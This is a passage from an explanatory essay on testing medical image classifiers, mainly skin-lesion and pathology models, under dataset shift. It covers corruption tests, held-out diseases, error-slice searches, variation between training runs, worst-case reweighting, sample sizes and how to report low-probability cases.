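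Tests can also examine what a model has learned about the hospital itself. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) measures how strongly a model's internal representations of slides cluster by hospital. This measurement requires no diagnoses. According to the review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), many models for tissue images encode the hospital's artefacts more strongly than the biology. This is a warning sign, but a classifier trained on top of such a model may not use the information about the hospital.

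### Corrupted, altered and newly collected images

A held-out hospital differs from the others in many ways, so a drop in accuracy there could have several causes. Graded corruptions, such as the blur and noise that Ovadia and colleagues used, change one thing at a time and show how quickly performance falls. But a classifier that handles corrupted images well may still fail on images from a new source. Koh and colleagues cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image collection but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

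Developers can also compare a classifier's outputs on two versions of the same image, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a contrastive evaluation (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). For example, Butler and colleagues mention melanoma classifiers that rely on rulers or pen marks in the photographs, so developers could remove the marks and see whether the probabilities change. *CAMEO* (2026) places the same lesions on backgrounds with a different skin tone.

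This kind of test would suit the classifier that associates bright light with moles. Developers could brighten 300 dim photographs of melanomas and count how often the doctor's decision changes from biopsy to discharge. The test is easy to run, but developers must first suspect that lighting affects the classifier, and an artificially brightened photograph may differ from one taken in bright light.

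Newly collected images can contain differences that nobody anticipated. Skin-lesion researchers have several outside collections available, and *SWiFT* (2025) tests on four, ranging from 656 to 16,577 images. *DermAI* (2025) presents a system for continually collecting new images, because tests across existing collections exposed weaknesses that cross-validation had missed.

Test sets built to find failures under shift often contain few examples of the cases that matter most. *CAMEO* has 100 images of darker skin, 50 of them melanomas. If a classifier missed five of the 50 melanomas, the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 4 to 21 percent.

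An outside collection may also overlap with the training data. *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (2026) notes that ISIC-2019, the training collection of the challenge that Combalia and colleagues analysed, includes the older HAM10000. ISIC-2019 is therefore an outside test for a classifier trained on HAM10000 only if the developers remove the shared images, as the *CAMEO* researchers did. *Benefit of Structured Representations* reports 501 exact duplicates in two collections of pet photographs.

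### Diseases missing from training

Developers can find out what a classifier does with an unknown disease by leaving a known one out of training and testing on it. BREEDS, which Jaeger and colleagues used, holds out subtypes of familiar classes in the same way. The important result for the doctor is which action the probabilities lead to.

Suppose the developers retrain the skin-lesion classifier without carcinomas. If it gives most carcinomas a high probability of melanoma, the doctor takes biopsies and little harm is done. If it classifies them as keratoses, which arise from the same type of skin cell, the doctor sends the patients home. Leaving out keratoses could instead lead to needless biopsies. The developers should therefore leave out each disease in turn. Even these tests can't show for certain how the classifier will treat basal-cell carcinoma, which may resemble none of the four.

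### Searching for groups with many errors

A classifier may work well overall but fail on a group that nobody thought to check. Some programs search for such groups using recorded attributes, such as the patient's age or the camera used. *VISLIX* (2025) names DivExplorer and SliceLine as examples. Others group images that a neural network represents similarly, so they can find failures linked to an attribute that nobody recorded. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the target as a coherent group whose average loss exceeds the overall average by a chosen amount. The search needs cases not used in training, because networks often fit their training data almost perfectly.

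Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, tested failure detection by planting three kinds of fault in chest X-ray classifiers. First, they trained a classifier for collapsed lungs on data in which tubes and other devices were misleadingly common among patients without the condition. Second, they used training data with very few side views of enlarged hearts. Third, they changed 30 percent of the positive labels for front views to negative.

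The table gives the share of a group's top ten cases that had the planted attribute. "No search" is the same share among all misclassified cases.

| Planted fault | No search | Images only | Images and recorded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading devices | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Rare side views | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Wrong training labels | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The search helped with the first two faults but hardly at all with the third. The figures also somewhat overstate how well the search would work in practice, because the program produced up to five groups per test and the researchers reported the one that best matched the planted fault. A hospital would not know which group that was.

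Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, use classifiers that first predict understandable features, such as "asymmetry", and then use these to predict the class. Their program finds the features most responsible for errors, groups the misclassified cases by them, and names the features that define each group. Because some groups reflect only noise, it ranks them partly by how consistently their members receive the same wrong label:

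1 − H / ln K

H is the entropy of the wrong labels in the group, and K is the number of classes. The result is 1 if every case receives the same label, so a group of melanomas that all receive forecast P has the same value as a group that all receive forecast Q. A search for groups with a high realised cost would rank the Q group first.

Any search through many groups will also find some that look bad by chance. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 10 percent everywhere, and a program examines 100 separate groups of 50 cases. On average, two or three groups will show an error rate of at least 20 percent. *GH-ESD* (2025) warns that groups with sharp boundaries are sensitive to such fluctuations. Developers should therefore check any suspicious group again on new cases.

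### Why one training run is not enough

Well-chosen test data can still mislead developers who test only one version of a classifier. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently on other data.

The table shows the accuracy of 50 networks trained on ImageNet that differed only in random choices, such as their starting values. They were tested on ordinary images, on images with the strongest level of several corruptions, and on ObjectNet, a collection of objects in unusual settings.

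| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The networks' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which networks would do better on corrupted ones. Networks with equal accuracy can also make many different errors. On ObjectNet, average accuracy varied little, but two networks gave different labels to 51 percent of the images, compared with 25 percent for ordinary images of the same classes.

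The researchers found similar differences in medicine. Two classifiers for diabetic eye disease were almost equally well calibrated on images from four familiar types of camera, but their calibration clearly differed on a fifth. Among ten classifiers for skin conditions, accuracy on one skin type, with 798 images, varied more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). I would treat this as a hint, because they tested four skin types and one such result among four is not very surprising. The darkest skin type had only 109 images, too few to judge.

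*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports a strong correlation between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy under shift. The two findings are compatible because classifiers that are much more accurate on ordinary data may usually be more accurate under shift too, even though classifiers with nearly the same ordinary accuracy still differ under shift.

A hospital should test the particular network it uses. Repeated training runs instead show whether the training procedure is reliable. Given the variation between runs at the fifth Camelyon17 hospital, the standard error of the average is 3.7 percentage points for three runs and 2.0 for ten. Koh and colleagues ask for ten runs on this dataset. If the developers retrain the network, the hospital should repeat its tests, even if accuracy on ordinary data hasn't changed.

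### Reweighting towards the worst case

A hospital with data from only one place can ask how much worse its results would be if difficult cases became more common. Suppose 10 percent of patients have cancer, and their average loss is 2.0 because the doctor misses some of the cancers. The other 90 percent have an average loss of 0.1 because she takes some needless biopsies. The average loss across all patients is 0.29. If the share with cancer grows to 30 percent, the average rises to 0.67, although the classifier is no worse at recognising either group.

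Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, developed a method that searches for the worst such change. The evaluator specifies which variables may change (W), which must keep their distribution (Z), and a share s. The method then finds the part of the data, of size s, with the highest average cost. If μ(W, Z) is the average cost of cases with given values of these variables, the worst-case cost is the maximum of

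average of h(W, Z) μ(W, Z) / s

where h is the share of each kind of case to keep. It lies between 0 and 1 and must average s within every value of Z. Looking at the worst third therefore means allowing any kind of case to become up to three times as common.

To see the effect of Z, suppose 20 percent of the photographs for each diagnosis are bright. The average loss on cancers is 8.0 in bright photographs and 0.5 in dim ones, which gives the overall average of 2.0. The loss on harmless lesions is always 0.1.

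| What may change | Average cost in the worst third |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.29 |
| Lighting, with the share of cancers fixed | 0.59 |
| Lighting and the share of cancers | 0.67 |

The second row shows the effect of lighting alone. The result also depends on the share s. If every photograph at the new hospital is bright, bright photographs are five times as common as before, so the evaluator would need to examine the worst fifth. With the share of cancers held fixed, the average loss in that fifth is 0.89.

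Subbaswamy and colleagues used the method to estimate how a sepsis diagnosis program would perform if doctors ordered a certain laboratory test more or less often while the patients stayed the same. Doctors ordered the test for 11 percent of patients at the first hospital and 23 percent at a second. Among the worst 39 percent of cases in the first hospital's data, the rate was also 23 percent. The program's actual accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for those cases and well within the estimate's 95 percent interval.

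This is encouraging but limited evidence, since the two hospitals belong to the same network and have similar patients. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, because a program that never diagnosed sepsis would be about 98 percent accurate at the first hospital, where only 2.1 percent of patients had it.

Like all reweighting methods, this one cannot evaluate situations missing from the data. Small shares also need large samples because the variance of the estimate grows with 1/s², so halving the share s can require up to four times as many cases. If the estimate of μ smooths over a rare group with high losses, the method will underestimate the worst case.

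### Tail averages and the fragility measure

A tail average is the average over the worst part of a distribution, such as the 10 percent of cases with the highest losses. It can mislead when applied to the losses of individual patients. Suppose that in every 100 patients, a doctor misses one cancer, for a loss of 20, and takes nine needless biopsies, for a loss of 1 each. The average loss is 0.29. The worst 10 percent of patients include all the errors, so their average loss is 2.9, which is exactly ten times the overall average and adds no information.

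Tail averages are more informative when they compare groups. *WILDS* includes product reviews by many users and measures accuracy for each user. Average accuracy was 71.9 percent, but accuracy at the tenth percentile of users was 53.8 percent. A hospital could similarly measure accuracy for each camera or clinic, if each has enough cases.

Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, propose a measure that gives more weight to confident errors. For two classes, it compares every patient who has the disease with every patient who doesn't. The ranking error ε is the healthy patient's predicted probability of disease minus the sick patient's, so it is positive when the classifier ranks the two in the wrong order. The Fragility Index is the smallest k for which, under every reweighting of the pairs,

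average ε ≤ k × distance of the reweighted data from the original data

This is the version with a target of zero for the average ranking error. If the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, k can usually be found by solving

k ln(average of exp(ε / k)) = 0

A few large positive errors raise k greatly because of the exponential. In an example from the paper, classifiers A′ and B′ each assess two sick and two healthy patients.

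| Classifier | Sick patients | Healthy patients | Accuracy | AUC | Fragility Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A′ | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.2 and 0.7 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.073 |
| B′ | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.8 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.163 |

Both classifiers rank one pair wrongly, A′ by 0.1 and B′ by 0.2. The index also limits how common large errors can be. The share of pairs with an error of at least θ is at most exp(−θ/k). For θ = 0.5, this limit is 0.1 percent for A′ and 4.7 percent for B′.

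With more than two classes, Cui and colleagues calculate an index for every ordered pair of classes and average them with equal weights. This keeps common classes from outweighing rare ones, but it doesn't account for how harmful each mistake is. Mistaking a melanoma for a mole counts no more than mistaking it for a carcinoma, so the index doesn't distinguish failures like Q from failures like P.

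### How many cases are enough?

If a failure occurs in a share r of cases, the chance that n independent cases contain none is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for r gives the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the failure rate, which is about 3/n. If a test of 300 cases finds no failures, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 1 percent. With one failure in 300 cases, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent.

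This calculation applies separately to each group. If bright photographs make up 2 percent of a hospital's cases, it takes about 15,000 random cases to supply 300 of them. Targeted sampling needs only those 300, because the hospital can recognise and select bright photographs without knowing the diagnosis.

A targeted sample overrepresents the chosen group, so the evaluator has to correct for this when calculating an overall failure rate. Suppose bright photographs make up 2 percent of all photographs, and she finds 30 failures among 300 bright photographs and 7 among 700 others. The overall rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.2 percent. Dividing 37 by 1,000 would give 3.7 percent. The cases should also come from different patients, since 300 photographs of 60 people provide much less evidence than 300 photographs of 300 people.

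### Reporting the low-probability cases

For cases in which the true class received little probability, I suggest that evaluators report three things.

1. **How many there are.** Count the cases whose p_y is below the threshold derived from the costs (1/21 for a cancer and 20/21 for a harmless lesion), where the division among the wrong classes can affect the decision.
2. **Where the remaining probability went.** Add up the probabilities of the wrong classes that call for the same action, here biopsy or discharge, and count how many cases led to each action.
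3. **What the decisions cost.** Give the average realised cost over all cases for each site and true class, with an interval.

Here is what part of such a report might look like. All the figures are invented.

| Site and true class | Cases | p_y below threshold | Of these, biopsy | Of these, discharge | Average cost per case (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old hospital, melanoma | 300 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 0.20 (0.07 to 0.58) |
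| New hospital, melanoma | 300 | 60 | 15 | 45 | 3.00 (2.28 to 3.90) |
| Old hospital, mole | 300 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.14) |
| New hospital, mole | 300 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 0.20 (0.16 to 0.25) |

At the new hospital, five times as many melanomas receive a very low probability, but 15 times as many patients with melanoma go home, so the way the classifier divides the remaining probability has also become more dangerous. To average over the whole hospital, the evaluator must weight the rows by how common each class is. If melanomas make up 10 percent of the new hospital's cases and moles the rest, the average cost is 0.48, compared with 0.11 for the same mix at the old hospital.

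The second item should include counts because averages can hide dangerous forecasts. If half the low-probability melanomas receive P and half receive Q, their average vector is (0.01, 0.49, 0.49, 0.01). A doctor would take a biopsy if she saw this vector, but she sees P or Q for each patient and sends half of them home. Diseases without an entry in the vector, such as basal-cell carcinoma, need their own rows.

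Developers shouldn't rank classifiers using only the cases where the true class received low probability. Evaluators can identify these cases only after learning the diagnosis, and the set differs for each classifier. Suppose one classifier gives ten melanomas a very low probability, and the doctor sends five of those patients home. Another gives 100 melanomas a very low probability, and the doctor sends 20 of those patients home. The first looks worse because 50 percent of these patients are sent home, compared with 20 percent for the second, but it causes a quarter of the harm.

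Such a ranking would also reward dishonest probabilities. A classifier that gave every class at least 0.05 would have no melanomas below the threshold, but it would always give the two cancers a combined probability of at least 0.10, so the doctor would biopsy everyone. A proper score encourages honest forecasts only if the evaluator applies it to all cases, or to a selection that doesn't depend on the outcome. The evaluator can use the low-probability cases to help explain a failure, but should compare classifiers on the whole test set, using the realised cost or a proper score.

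### Wrong labels and reused tests

Some apparent failures are errors in the labels. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 lesions labelled as melanomas, but 20 of them are really moles. The classifier correctly gives these 20 a high probability of being moles, and wrongly does the same for ten real melanomas. The evaluator counts 30 failures, each with a loss of 20, for a total of 600. The ten real failures account for only 200 of that. For a given number of label errors, their share of the apparent failures grows as real failures become rarer.

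Pathologists should re-examine the cases where the classifier gave the recorded diagnosis a low probability, without seeing its output. But re-examining only these cases favours the classifier, because it corrects label errors that count against the classifier but not those that count in its favour. If the original pathologist and the classifier both mistook a melanoma for a mole, nobody would look at it again. Pathologists should therefore also re-examine a random sample of the other cases. The hospital should check whether both hospitals use the same diagnostic criteria.

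Reusing a test set makes its results too optimistic. Suppose developers try 20 classifiers that are all 80 percent accurate and keep the one that does best on the same 300 cases. If their errors are independent, the winner will score about 84 percent on average. Similar classifiers share many errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

The usual remedy is to choose a classifier on one set of data and test it on another. *CAMEO* set aside 342 images that were never used to select a model. For tests under shift, the data used to choose a classifier should also come from a different source than the training data, like the fourth hospital in Camelyon17. Koh and colleagues found that choosing with data from that hospital gave better results at the fifth hospital than choosing with data from the training hospitals. Once developers have used a test to find and repair a fault, they need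 new cases to check the repair.
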